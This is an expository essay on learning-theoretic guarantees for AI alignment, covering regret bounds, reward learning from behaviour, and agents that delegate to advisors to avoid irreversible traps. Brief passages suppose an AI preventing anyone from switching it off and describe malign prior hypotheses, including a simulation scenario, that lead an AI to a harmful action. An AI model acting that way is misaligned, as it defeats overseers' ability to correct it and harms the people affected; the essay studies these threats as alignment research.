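If a hypothesis class is rich enough to describe the real world, a bound proportional to the number of hypotheses is too large to be useful, since there can be 2^100 environments with 100-bit descriptions. *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) studies an agent that knows only that its environment is one of N arbitrary possibilities. The paper gives an algorithm that, with high probability, is near-optimal on all but about N log² N steps, and proves a matching lower bound. Doing much better requires assumptions about the environments.

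Results on bandits suggest that regret might depend on how much information the agent has to learn, which is closer to the logarithm of N. In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, Russo and Van Roy (2014) studied an algorithm that draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. They proved bounds that grow with the entropy of the optimal action, which measures the agent's initial uncertainty about which action is best. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) gives the bound as √(ΓHT), where H is this entropy and Γ, the information ratio, reflects how much reward the algorithm gives up for the information it gains. With ten equally likely candidates for the best arm, H = ln 10, or about 2.3. If the agent starts out 90% sure of one arm and considers the other nine equally likely, H is about 0.54,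 and for the same Γ the bound is about half as large.

For reinforcement learning we might hope for a bound of the form

C^α · τ^β · T^δ, with δ < 1,

up to a constant and logarithmic factors. Here C is the length in bits of the shortest description of the environment, and α, β and δ are constants. The diameter τ is the longest expected time the agent needs to get from one state to another if it takes the quickest route. Some such quantity has to appear, because as τ grows without limit a state can become impossible to leave. Kosoy shows in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that no bound of this form can hold.

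Her counterexample is a terminal with two keys, 0 and 1, and a secret password of L digits. If the player types L digits and the password is wrong, the terminal clears and the player starts again. The right password leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step for as long as the player keeps pressing 0. Pressing 1 there restarts the game. Every other state gives no reward.

The description is short because it contains only the rules, which are the same for every password, and the L digits. The diameter is also small, at most 2L − 1 presses, since the player may have to finish a wrong entry before entering the password. No move is irreversible. But the player learns from a wrong attempt only that this one password was wrong. With L = 20 there are 1,048,576 passwords, and a player who tries them one by one needs about half a million attempts on average, or 10 million presses. Doubling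 L to 40 roughly doubles the description and the diameter, and multiplies the expected number of presses by about two million.

This rules out the bound. Suppose the player presses keys for T = L · 2^L/4 steps. That is enough to try at most a quarter of the passwords, so for at least three quarters of them the player earns nothing, while somebody who knew the password would earn almost T. The regret, averaged over passwords, is therefore about ¾T or more. For L = 40, T is about 11 trillion and the regret is at least 8.2 trillion. If the proposed bound were C · τ · √T, it would come to only about 260 billion, even allowing 1,000 bits for the description. With larger exponents, the contradiction still appears, but at longer passwords, because T grows exponentially with L and C and τ don't.

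The bandit result still holds because its bound includes Γ. The player needs 20 bits of information to know a 20-digit binary password, but the first wrong attempt supplies only about 1.4 millionths of a bit. A bound that counts the bits an agent needs must also account for how much regret the agent incurs to obtain each one.

### Structure and random information

Kosoy concludes that the problem is with the guarantee rather than the agent, since no agent could find a random password faster. One response is to exclude such environments. She cites Ronca and De Giacomo, who assume that an agent acting at random has a high probability of reaching every state. This assumption rules out the game, because random typing almost never produces a long password. Kosoy calls it an interesting starting point but clearly not general enough.

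She proposes to change what counts as regret. In Bayesian regret, epistemic uncertainty is about which hypothesis is true, and the agent has regret for not knowing this. Aleatoric uncertainty is about chance events within a hypothesis. It adds no regret, because the best policy is also chosen without knowing how those events will turn out. The same uncertainty can be described as either kind. Suppose we replace the two hypotheses about the lamp machine's wiring with a single one, that a fair coin decided the wiring when the machine was built. The agent's observations would have the same probabilities as before. But the best policy for this single hypothesis is also chosen without knowing the wiring, so the Bayes-optimal agent's regret falls from 0.625 to zero.

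If we classify a random password as chance, the agent has no regret for failing to guess it. But if we classified everything as chance, every Bayes-optimal agent would have zero regret and the bound would be uninformative. We need a principled way to decide what counts as chance, and Kosoy looks for one in algorithmic statistics, which separates the structured information in an object from the random information.

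The sophistication of a string x is the length of the shortest program p that outputs x when run on some input y, where p and y together are at most c bits longer than the shortest description of x. A record of a million coin flips has a very long shortest description but a low sophistication, because p can just copy its input and y can hold all the flips. In the password game, p contains the rules and y contains the password.

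Let S be the sophistication of the environment and R the remaining, random information in bits. The bound Kosoy hopes for is

S^α · 2^(ηR) · τ^β · T^δ,

where η is another constant. An agent may need exponentially long to find random information, but only polynomially long to learn structure. Consider an environment with 1,000 bits of structure and a 20-bit password. The factor of 2^C from the simplicity prior would be 2^1020, or about 10^307. If α and η are both 1, the factor S^α · 2^(ηR) is only about a billion.

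In 2023 this epistemic regret bound was a research target, not a theorem. Kosoy noted that the allowance c must be chosen carefully because it affects how the information divides into structure and chance. A later paper from her agenda, *Stringological Sequence Prediction I*, proves a related result in a much simpler setting. Its algorithms predict a fixed sequence one symbol at a time, and one of its bounds limits their mistakes in terms of the size of the smallest straight-line program for the sequence. A straight-line program builds a long string by joining shorter ones it has already built. Starting from "ab" and doubling twenty times, for example, gives about two million letters in twenty-one instructions. The algorithms are efficient, which is progress for the agenda, but they don't choose actions or seek rewards. A predictor also sees the correct symbol after each guess, so it would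 make at most 20 mistakes on a 20-digit password. The password game is hard because feedback arrives only after a complete and correct entry, and the paper leaves this difficulty for later work.

### Which mistakes, and when

Regret is a sum, so a bound on it doesn't distinguish a few severe mistakes from many slight ones. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) gives the example of an algorithm that chooses drug treatments. Suppose it treats 10,000 patients and its total regret is 100, where 1 is the difference between the best and the worst outcome. Every patient may have received a treatment that was 1% worse than the best, or 100 patients may have received the worst treatment possible. The paper also shows that an algorithm with an optimal regret bound can make serious mistakes infinitely often, as long as they become rare enough.

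Dann and colleagues propose a stronger guarantee, Uniform-PAC (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). With high probability, it limits the number of mistakes worse than ε, for every ε at once. If the limit is proportional to 1/ε², for example, the limit on mistakes worse than 0.01 is a hundred times the limit on mistakes worse than 0.1. They also prove that no algorithm can both limit the number of small mistakes in this way and keep its expected regret sublinear on all two-armed bandits. To limit its mistakes, an algorithm must eventually stop testing an arm that looks slightly worse. There is a small chance that this arm is actually better and its early results were bad luck. If so, the algorithm loses a fixed amount in every later round, which makes its expected regret linear.

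An expected value can also hide rare disasters. If one run in a million loses nearly everything over a million rounds, this adds only about 1 to the expected regret. In *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, Fan and Glynn (2021) prove that algorithms designed to minimise expected regret necessarily have this kind of weakness. The probability of a very large regret falls off slowly, much as in a Cauchy distribution, where the chance of exceeding x shrinks only about as fast as 1/x. Regret can also grow much faster than the usual theory suggests if the problem departs even slightly from the assumptions. Fan and Glynn can make large losses rarer by having the algorithm explore more, which may be worth some extra regret on average for a system that will be deployed only once.

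A regret bound also leaves open when the agent will make its bad choices. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* that even a Uniform-PAC algorithm may choose a terrible policy at some very late step. Their own guarantee limits, with high probability, how bad the agent's choice can be in every round. At best, this limit shrinks roughly as 1/√t, where t is the round number, so it is about ten times tighter in round 10,000 than in round 100. Algorithms that permanently discard an arm once it looks bad enough can achieve this rate, but UCB-type optimistic algorithms cannot. Even this guarantee allows the worst possible choice in the first few rounds, when the agent has learned almost nothing.

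## How a performance guarantee becomes an alignment guarantee

A regret bound limits how much utility an agent can lose. If that utility measures what the user values, the bound also limits how often the agent does things the user would consider very bad. Kosoy made this point in 2018 and added that the bound can hold even when the agent never observes the utility. This is possible because regret is defined using the user's values, whether or not the agent has seen them.

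### From low regret to rare disasters

Keep utility on its scale from 0 to 1. At each step there is a highest expected utility that the agent could still reach if it knew its environment and acted perfectly from then on. The best action leaves this figure unchanged on average, and a worse action lowers it. The agent's regret is the expected sum of these reductions. Call an action a disaster if it lowers the figure by at least 0.5, and let p be the probability that the agent ever takes such an action. Disasters then contribute at least 0.5p to its regret, so

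p ≤ 2 × regret.

An agent with a regret of 0.01 therefore has at most a 2% chance of causing a disaster, whether or not anybody foresaw that kind of disaster.

The argument needs a bound that holds in the agent's actual environment and for the user's actual utility function. Such a bound limits the loss from bad decisions, but not from bad luck. Suppose an agent can choose between a certain utility of 0.5 and a fair coin toss that yields 1 or 0. Both options have the same expected utility, so an agent that tosses the coin has no regret, even though the user gets 0 half the time. If the user would find that gamble unacceptable, these utilities don't represent the user's values.

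Discounting weakens the conclusion for late events. With γ = 0.999, the steps after 5,000 together carry only about 0.7% of the total weight, so an agent could ruin everything at that point and still have regret below 0.01.

A 2% limit on the probability of catastrophe is far too high. To lower the limit to one in a million, regret must be at most 0.0000005. The regret bound in Kosoy's 2019 paper shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the horizon, so reducing it from 0.01 to that level would take a horizon about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ times as long. The real risk may be much lower than the limit, but the theorem gives no reason to think so.

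### Learning values from behaviour

An agent that never sees the utility must get evidence about it elsewhere, most obviously from what people do. Suppose the lamp agent knows that button A is the switch but not whether the owner wants the lamp green or red. It watches the owner, who presses the correct button 80% of the time. If three presses in a row are correct for someone who wants green, the probability that the owner wants green rises from 50% to 98.5%. The agent can then take over and get green after 90% of presses, compared with 74% for the owner, who sometimes presses the wrong button.

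The agent improves on the owner here by removing random slips. Learning from a person who lacks an ability that the AI has is much harder. Kosoy imagines being offered a game against the chess champion Garry Kasparov, in which she would win or lose $100. She refuses because she would almost certainly lose. An AI that could beat Kasparov sees only the refusal. Perhaps she expected to lose, doesn't want money, or thinks playing chess is wrong. If the AI can't tell which reason is right, it doesn't know whether to play on her behalf.

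Kosoy avoids this difficulty in her regret bound for delegative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the AI infers values from an advisor's actions, by assuming that the advisor's most likely action is always optimal. The advisor may make mistakes often, as long as no mistake is more common than the right action. The chess example violates this assumption because accepting the bet is optimal for an AI that can win, but Kosoy would nearly always refuse it.

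Kosoy relates the problem to the basic idea in computer science that finding a solution can be much harder than checking one. People may recognise a good result that they could never have produced. She therefore proposed a protocol in which the person also learns from the AI. For example, the person may want to match up the points of two large networks so that their connections correspond, but usually can't do it. The AI can offer answers to several tasks the person might have in mind and see which answer the person accepts. But some advice could manipulate the person or do other lasting damage, so the AI must also learn which kinds of advice are safe.

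### Goals and irrationality

Watching the lamp's owner worked because we assumed the owner is usually right. An owner who wants red but reliably confuses the buttons would behave exactly like one who wants green and presses the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, generalize this ambiguity. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour p(R).

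Armstrong and Mindermann first prove that every reward function is compatible with every behaviour, given a suitable planner. Their one-line proof is to choose the planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. Watching an ideal agent in enough different environments removes other ambiguities in learning rewards, but not this one, because they already assume that the observer can predict the person perfectly.

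Whatever an agent does, its regret under some compatible reward function is at least half the largest regret any policy could have. Suppose the agent at the lamp machine has no idea which colour the owner wants. If it presses at random, it gets each colour half the time and loses 0.4 per press compared with the best policy, which is half the 0.8 it would lose by pursuing the wrong colour.

Researchers usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring simpler explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help. Three useless explanations are nearly as short as any description of the behaviour itself: the person wants nothing and acts this way regardless, wants to do exactly what they do, or wants the opposite and always picks the worst option. An inverted version of the correct explanation, (−p, −R), in which the person has the opposite values and is wrong about everything,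 is about as complex as the correct one. To choose among these explanations, the AI needs assumptions about what people want or how they plan, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. It can't learn these from any amount of observation.

This part of the argument is less rigorous than the first theorem. A critic objected that the shortest program for a person's behaviour might use the person's real values and biases, in which case a search for short programs would find those first. Armstrong answered that the correct explanation must also specify which behaviours are biases, for example that being swayed by an irrelevant number is one but paying more for better chocolate isn't, and that this extra information should make the explanation longer. Neither side has proved its case. The inverted explanation is a problem even if the critic is right, because its two minus signs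 add only a few bits, and a change of programming language could make the inverted version the shorter one.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy replies by proposing a measure of how agent-like a behaviour is. It scores how well the behaviour maximises some utility function, then subtracts the length of that function's description. Suppose a behaviour takes a million bits to describe. A utility function that rewards exactly this behaviour also takes about a million bits, so the score is close to zero. If the behaviour also maximises a 10,000-bit function well, that function could score up to 990,000. The measure therefore favours explanations in which a fairly simple goal accounts for a lot of complicated behaviour over contrived ones.

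This is a good answer to the claim that any utility function fits equally well, but it doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann. Kosoy's measure counts only goals that a person is good at achieving, which excludes the possibility that the person has the opposite goals and is systematically bad at achieving them. That assumption is sensible, but it is also normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. They disagree with Kosoy mainly about whether a short, general assumption is enough, and less about whether one is necessary.

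Nobody has shown that Kosoy's performance guarantee is enough to guarantee alignment. She conjectured that if a behaviour is ideal for two utility functions, the functions must agree in all important respects. She later noted that the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions may be true. She also notes that inferring values from behaviour is presumably exact only for an ideal agent, who couldn't do any better with an AI's help. For real people, errors in the inferred values might cancel out whatever the AI gains by pursuing them more competently.

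### How wrong can a learned utility be?

If an AI pursues an estimate of the user's utility, its true regret can exceed a bound on its regret measured by that estimate. Suppose the estimated expected utility of every policy is within 0.05 of the true value. An agent whose regret is 0.01 by the estimate may then have a true regret of up to 0.11, because the estimate can be 0.05 too high for the agent's policy and 0.05 too low for the best one. The upper limit on the probability of a disaster rises from 2% to 22%.

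In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Joar Skalse sets out a research programme on how close a learned reward function has to be to the intended one, which learning methods get that close, and what happens when their assumptions about people are slightly wrong. "Close" needs a careful definition. Suppose the true reward for a green lamp is 0.001 and the learned one is −0.001. The numbers are almost the same, but the agent will do the opposite of what the owner wants. With a learned reward of 1,000, the agent would behave perfectly, even though that number is much further from the true one.

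*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (ICML 2025), which Skalse lists among the programme's results, compares a reward model's expected error on data with the regret of a policy trained on that model. It proves that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low worst-case regret. It also proves that for any fixed expected error, however small, regret can still be large under some realistic data distributions.

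The two theorems are compatible because what counts as "sufficiently low" error depends on the data. Suppose an AI chooses among many actions, each of which makes up at least one in 10,000 of the examples. The regret of choosing the action with the highest learned reward is then at most 10,000 times the average error, so an average error of one in a million keeps regret to at most 0.01. Now suppose that one harmful action makes up only one in a million examples, and the model gives it a reward of 1 when its true reward is 0. If the model is right about everything else, its average error is still one in a million. But the AI chooses the action with the highest learned reward, so it will choose the harmful one every time, even though the data barely covers it.

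Developers often train language models with a penalty for straying too far from a reference policy. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* finds that similar problems persist under such penalties. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves regret bounds, with an explicit term for errors in the model, for agents with a common penalty of this type. But the analysis assumes that very large random errors are rare, and the paper notes that the penalty may fail when they aren't.

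More data doesn't necessarily help either. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) studies learners that choose from a fixed set of reward models, none of which is exactly right. For every such learner, some true reward forces a regret of the order of

√(Cε) + R√(C log M / N).

Here ε is the error of the best available model, N is the amount of data, M is the number of models, R is the largest possible reward, and C is larger when the data covers the relevant behaviour poorly. A million times as much data makes the second term a thousand times smaller but leaves the first unchanged. With C = 100 and ε = 0.0001, the first term is 0.1, ignoring constant factors.

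Results on learning from demonstration have a similar limit. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes an expert who chooses better actions more often, according to a fixed formula, but allows small departures from the formula. If the expert is either more or less consistent than the formula assumes, the loss grows with the square of the mismatch, so halving the mismatch cuts the loss to a quarter. But the learned reward carries over to new environments only about as well as the expert's behaviour reflects the intended reward, so the AI will learn any systematic mistake the expert makes.

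### Does safety follow too easily?

Suppose someone overcomes all this and proves a regret bound for the user's true utility. One could then argue, as Kosoy does, that the AI would be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off. If the AI seized control of its off switch, the user would lose a great deal of utility, which would violate the bound, so the AI won't do it. Byrnes, in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, finds this suspiciously easy. Whenever he considers an algorithm that might plausibly reach human-level ability, he concludes that making it provably corrigible is very hard, yet here corrigibility seems to appear without explanation.

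Byrnes objects that the premise will be as hard to prove as safety itself, not that the inference is invalid. Suppose that an advanced AI's goals stop making sense when it revises its concepts, and that only a special feature of the algorithm can prevent this. If the failure leads to poor performance, no general proof can give a good regret bound for algorithms without the feature. Any proof of a good bound therefore has to show how the feature prevents the failure. Existing regret proofs never mention such problems, and Byrnes expects this is because the algorithms they cover are too simple to have them.

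Byrnes's main example is inner misalignment, where a system trained for one objective ends up pursuing another. In one of Kosoy's protocols, the AI predicts what a person will do and how the person will later judge the results. Byrnes accepts that the protocol is safe if the predictions are accurate and nothing leaks through side channels. But the AI has to foresee the consequences of an idea better than the person about to write it down, so it may need to have had the idea already. He doubts that an algorithm that only adjusts the probabilities of a list of hypotheses can do this. He thinks it takes a system that chooses what to think about, sets itself subgoals and learns which lines of thought are productive. A system that pursues understanding this way might find it useful to prevent anyone from switching it off.

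Kosoy agrees that capable agents must learn to direct their own thinking, but she doesn't accept that this invalidates her approach. She says her work on agents that choose which computations to run is an attempt to formalise such learning. Besides drawing the comparison with cryptography, she argues that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have a Bayesian regret that goes to zero as γ approaches 1, for some natural prior. She believes this is true of deep reinforcement learning too, although nobody yet knows how to describe the right prior or how quickly the regret shrinks.

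### Malign hypotheses

Byrnes doesn't see how inner misalignment could arise in a Bayesian agent, which seems only to update a list of numbers. Kosoy replies that the problem remains, as malign hypotheses in the prior. If the hypotheses are programs, as they are for AIXI, some may contain simulated agents with their own goals. Such a program might predict perfectly for years, then make a false prediction when believing it would lead the AI to do something terrible.

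Paul Christiano described one way this could happen. A superintelligence somewhere else runs many simulations of the AI's situation, so the AI can't tell whether it is on Earth or in a simulation. At a critical moment, the simulations depart from what would happen on Earth by rewarding a harmful action. An AI that believes it is probably in a simulation takes the action, which causes real harm if the AI is actually on Earth.

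Kosoy responded in 2018 that a regret bound covers this case along with all the others. In her delegative protocols, when an AI is unsure which hypothesis is true and the difference matters, it hands the decision to a human advisor. The advisor acts as a person on Earth would, so the AI discards the simulation hypothesis.

This works only if the AI is unsure whether it is in the simulation or on Earth. Suppose its prior favours shorter programs, and the program for the simulation is 20 bits shorter than the one for Earth, perhaps because specifying where on Earth the AI is takes many bits. The simulation then starts out about a million times as probable. Both programs make the same predictions until the critical moment, so no earlier observation changes the odds, and the AI has almost no reason to ask for help. The regret bound also fails, because dividing a Bayesian bound by Earth's prior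 probability makes it at least a million times larger. Kosoy acknowledges that the attack might succeed if the malign hypothesis is overwhelmingly more likely, and suggests designing the prior to prevent this, for instance by giving the AI's own source code a short description.

By 2023 Kosoy had made the AI's beliefs part of her definition of alignment. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* defines an AI as approximately aligned if it approximately maximises the user's expected utility according to the user's beliefs. The AI can still know more than the user, because it can start from the same beliefs and see more evidence. Kosoy holds that this condition implies inner alignment, because an AI whose initial beliefs are close enough to the user's shouldn't settle on a hypothesis that the user would have rejected. Her argument that one of her designs would satisfy the condition depends on an informal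 conjecture that two agents of a certain kind, in the same universe and with similar priors and mostly shared evidence, will reach similar beliefs.

The step from low regret to safety is sound, and Byrnes doesn't dispute it. It is still an open question whether anyone can prove low regret for a sufficiently capable learner. Kosoy's reply turns inner misalignment into a definite mathematical question for an agent with a known prior, but nobody can write down the prior of a large neural network to check it for malign hypotheses. Her treatment of Christiano's scenario gives some support to Byrnes's prediction about what such proofs will have to contain, because the general theorem covers the scenario only if the prior gives Earth enough weight, and checking that requires studying the attack itself.

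## Irreversible mistakes and learning by asking for help

A regret bound can make disasters rare only if some agent can achieve it, and when mistakes are permanent, there may be no such agent. Kosoy illustrates this with two environments, which we can picture as machines with a left and a right button. In the first, the agent gets a reward of 1 per step as long as it presses left, but pressing right makes the reward 0 forever. In the second, the buttons are swapped.

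Suppose a policy presses left first with probability p and right first with probability 1 − p. Pressing left is fatal in the second environment, and pressing right is fatal in the first. One of these probabilities is at least one half, so in one of the two environments the policy loses, on average, at least about half of the available reward. A longer horizon doesn't help, because the policy can't tell the environments apart without risking a fatal press.

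Kosoy calls the dead state a trap. Formally, an action enters a trap if it lowers, on average, the best long-run value still achievable in the limit as γ approaches 1. A dead end that no policy can avoid is therefore not a trap, and in a 2018 discussion she gave the heat death of the universe as a possible example. For a fixed γ the definition is less precise, and a trap is an action that loses a substantial share of the value.

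Learning theorists usually assume there are no traps, or prove episodic bounds, which ignore lasting damage. Kosoy points out that algorithms with good episodic guarantees in general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. An agent that picks one of the two buttons at random on 1% of steps has a 0.5% chance of pressing the fatal one at each step, so its chance of lasting 1,000 steps is below 1%. This is acceptable in a game that restarts, but not when flying a spaceship or operating on a patient. Training in a simulator may not solve the problem, because the simulator may leave out details that matter. An agent can also be so cautious that it never presses a harmless button. Kosoy's earlier *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduced an advisor to address both problems.

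### Delegating an action

A person who can do a task safely knows how to avoid its traps, but much of that knowledge is intuitive and hard to write down, which makes it difficult to give to a machine. In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can take an ordinary action or delegate to an advisor, who then chooses one of the ordinary actions. The advisor's action has the same effect as if the agent had taken it, and the agent sees which action the advisor chose and what state came next. Other researchers had studied agents that ask for help since the 1990s, but Kosoy knew of no earlier regret bound for them.

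The theorem assumes that the advisor never takes an action that enters a trap and that, in every state, there is some long-run optimal action it takes with probability greater than ε (epsilon). Kosoy calls such an advisor ε-sane. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* had already dropped her earlier requirement that the advisor's most likely action be optimal, but it instead assumed that the agent could see the reward directly.

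With a sane advisor, the two-button problem is easy. The agent delegates once and watches which button the advisor presses. If the advisor presses left, left is safe, because a sane advisor would never press it in the second environment. The agent can press left from then on without asking again.

In general, the agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the advisor's behaviour. Kosoy's algorithm then works as follows:

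1. At the start of every interval of T steps, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and adopts the best policy for that hypothesis.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis still in play. If so, the agent acts. Otherwise it delegates.
3. It updates its probabilities on what it observes, including the advisor's choice if it delegated.
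4. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η (eta).

If the agent discards the hypothesis it is following, then for the rest of the interval it takes any action that passes the check in step 2, and delegates when no action passes.

Suppose a machine has a slow button that earns 0.5 per step and two unmarked buttons. One unmarked button runs the machine fast and earns 1 per step, and the other wrecks it. The advisor knows which is which but, out of habit, presses slow 80% of the time and fast 20%. The agent has two hypotheses about which unmarked button is fast. Whichever hypothesis it draws, it wants to press the button that would be fast. Under the other hypothesis the advisor would never press that button, so the agent delegates. Usually the advisor presses slow, which doesn't help the agent decide between the hypotheses. It takes five delegations on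 average for the advisor to press fast, which rules out one hypothesis. The agent then presses fast every time and earns 1 per step, while the advisor alone would average 0.6.

The example shows why the advisor only needs to take an optimal action occasionally. It also shows why an agent can't meet the theorem's bound just by delegating forever, since the bound compares the agent with the best policy, not with the advisor.

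Step 4 is there because most actions would be fatal under some far-fetched hypothesis, so an agent that took every hypothesis seriously might never stop asking for help. In step 4 the agent discards the least likely hypotheses, at the risk of discarding the true one. The probability of this is at most η(N − 1), which is 0.9% for ten hypotheses and a threshold of 0.001. If it happens, the check in step 2 no longer protects the agent.

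### The size of the bound

Kosoy proves that the agent's regret, averaged over the N hypotheses, is at most a constant C times

ηN + t̄/T + √((1 − γ)T ln N / η) + (1 − γ)T ln N · (1/ε + K)/η².

Here K is the number of actions, and a recoverable mistake can lose the agent roughly t̄ steps' worth of reward. The first term covers the risk of discarding the true hypothesis. The second covers recoverable mistakes whose effects last beyond the interval in which the agent made them. The third is the reward lost by following a wrong hypothesis while learning which one is right, and the fourth is the reward lost by delegating.

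The fourth term is finite because the agent learns something from each delegation. When the agent delegates because an action fails the check, at least one surviving hypothesis implies that the advisor never takes that action, while the hypothesis the agent has drawn implies that the advisor takes it with probability above ε. Both hypotheses have probability at least η, so the advisor's choice gives the agent, on average, information of at least order ηε. The agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηε).

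A lower threshold makes the first term smaller but the last two larger, and a longer interval makes the second smaller but the last two larger. Kosoy balances them by letting η shrink as (1 − γ)^(1/4) and T grow as the inverse of that. For a large enough γ, this gives a bound that holds under each hypothesis separately:

regret < C · [N⁶ ln N · (1/ε + K)(t̄ + 1)(1 − γ)]^(1/4).

She doesn't specify C, so these figures are illustrative. Let C = 1, ε = 0.1, K = 2 and t̄ = 1. For two hypotheses, the factors in front of 1 − γ multiply to about 1,065. For the regret to be below 0.1, 1 − γ must be below 0.0001/1,065, which means a horizon of about 10.6 million steps, or about four months at one step per second. For ten hypotheses, the horizon is about 5.5 × 10¹¹ steps, or about 17,500 years at the same rate.

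A regret of 0.1 isn't very safe either. By the earlier argument linking regret to disasters, it allows up to a 20% chance of an action that destroys half of the attainable value. Limiting that chance to 1% requires a regret of 0.005 and a horizon 160,000 times as long, which is about 1.7 trillion steps for two hypotheses.

The bound on requests for help is more encouraging. In the case with two hypotheses and 10.6 million steps, again with C = 1, there is at most a 20% chance that the agent delegates more than about 7,900 times, which is less than 0.1% of the steps. The number of requests grows only with the fourth root of the horizon, so a person could supervise a long-running agent with very little work after the early period.

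These are upper limits, and the true regret can be far smaller. In the two-button example, one delegation was enough. But the horizon in the bound grows with the sixth power of the number of hypotheses, so the theorem gives useful figures only when there are a handful of hypotheses. Its main contribution is to show that an agent can achieve low regret relative to the best policy in a single run with traps, even if its advisor is mediocre.

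### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Kosoy's agent must track a probability for every hypothesis, which is practical only for a short list of hypotheses or a very simple class of environments. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses similarity between situations instead. In each of T rounds, the agent sees a situation described by n numbers and either acts or asks the advisor, called a mentor in the paper. An action's payoff is the probability that it avoids catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds. The agent never sees the payoffs, because people can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. Regret is the advisor's probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds minus the agent's.

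Sublinear regret is far too weak a guarantee when mistakes are irreversible. Suppose an agent's average risk of such a mistake per round falls as 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. Good bandit algorithms achieve this rate for their losses. Over a million rounds, the average risk is one in a thousand, and the chance of avoiding a mistake in every round is effectively zero. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to approach zero as T grows, while the number of requests for help grows more slowly than T.

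To decide when to ask for help, the agent relies on local generalization, the assumption that what the advisor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. For example, a doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray usually carries over to a 3.1 mm spot. If two situations are a distance d apart, using the advisor's action from one in the other changes the payoff by at most L · d compared with what the advisor would do there, where L is a constant that the agent doesn't need to know.

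This assumption is not enough. For any algorithm whose number of requests grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret approaches 1, the largest possible value. To prove this, Plaut and colleagues describe each situation by a single number between 0 and 1 and divide that range into many small sections. In every section one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other slightly risky, and knowing the answer for one section doesn't help with the next. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections, 1,000 requests and L = 1, at least 90% of the sections never get a request. The agent can only guess in those sections, so it is wrong in about 450,000 rounds. Each wrong action has an average risk of one in 40,000, so the agent's chance of getting through all the rounds is about one in 77,000, while the advisor would be certain to get through.

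The proof relies on an advisor whose correct action can flip arbitrarily from one section to the next. The positive theorem excludes this by assuming that the advisor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues measure simplicity by the VC dimension and the Littlestone dimension, two standard measures of how freely the policies in a class can vary between situations. The theorem holds if the Littlestone dimension is finite, or if the VC dimension is finite and the situations have some randomness, so that an adversary can't choose each of them exactly.

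The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers the weight when the policy wrongly predicts the advisor's answer. It picks a policy at random according to the weights, but before taking the action that policy recommends, it looks for a similar earlier situation in which the advisor took the same action. If there is none, it asks the advisor. It also sometimes asks at random, to keep learning. The algorithm makes few mistakes because of the weights, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one.

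Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of requests grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). With n = 1 and T = 1,000,000 rounds, these expressions equal 0.01 and 100,000. The regret is relative to the advisor, so the result is reassuring only if the advisor is almost always safe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no such advisor.

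### High reward without resets

An agent can avoid catastrophe and still achieve very little. The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in a single run where some actions are irreversible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can. The setting is a Markov decision process without resets, which may have traps and infinitely many states. Allowing infinitely many states matters because an agent in a finite environment could eventually ask about every state, whereas a real agent will probably never see exactly the same state twice.

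The proof reuses the algorithm for avoiding catastrophe. An agent can earn less than its advisor because it takes worse actions than the advisor would in the same states, or because its earlier actions led it to worse states. The second kind of loss is harder to limit because it includes traps. But the algorithm never observes payoffs, so its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues therefore choose the payoff function afterwards, using one that captures the chance of moving into the worse states. If the total regret for avoiding catastrophe is at most R, the regret in reward is at most (T + 1)R.

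As R shrinks slowly with T, this product grows a little more slowly than T. Both the regret and the number of requests grow roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

For n = 1, the exponent is 3/4, and the agent makes about 32,000 requests in a million steps, ignoring constants. For n = 10, the exponent is 21/22, and the agent makes more than 500,000 requests in a million steps. It would need 10²² steps to bring the rate down to one request in ten steps. A useful description of a hospital ward or a road takes far more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely sublinear for large n, and expect that an initial set of recorded data would considerably reduce the number of requests.

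This theorem and Kosoy's make different assumptions about the advisor. Suppose the advisor of the three-button machine always presses slow. Kosoy's theorem doesn't apply, because this advisor never takes an optimal action. The theorem by Plaut and colleagues can still apply, but it guarantees only about the 0.5 per step that the advisor gets. It also holds if the advisor sometimes enters traps, but then it guarantees only that the agent will do about as badly as the advisor.

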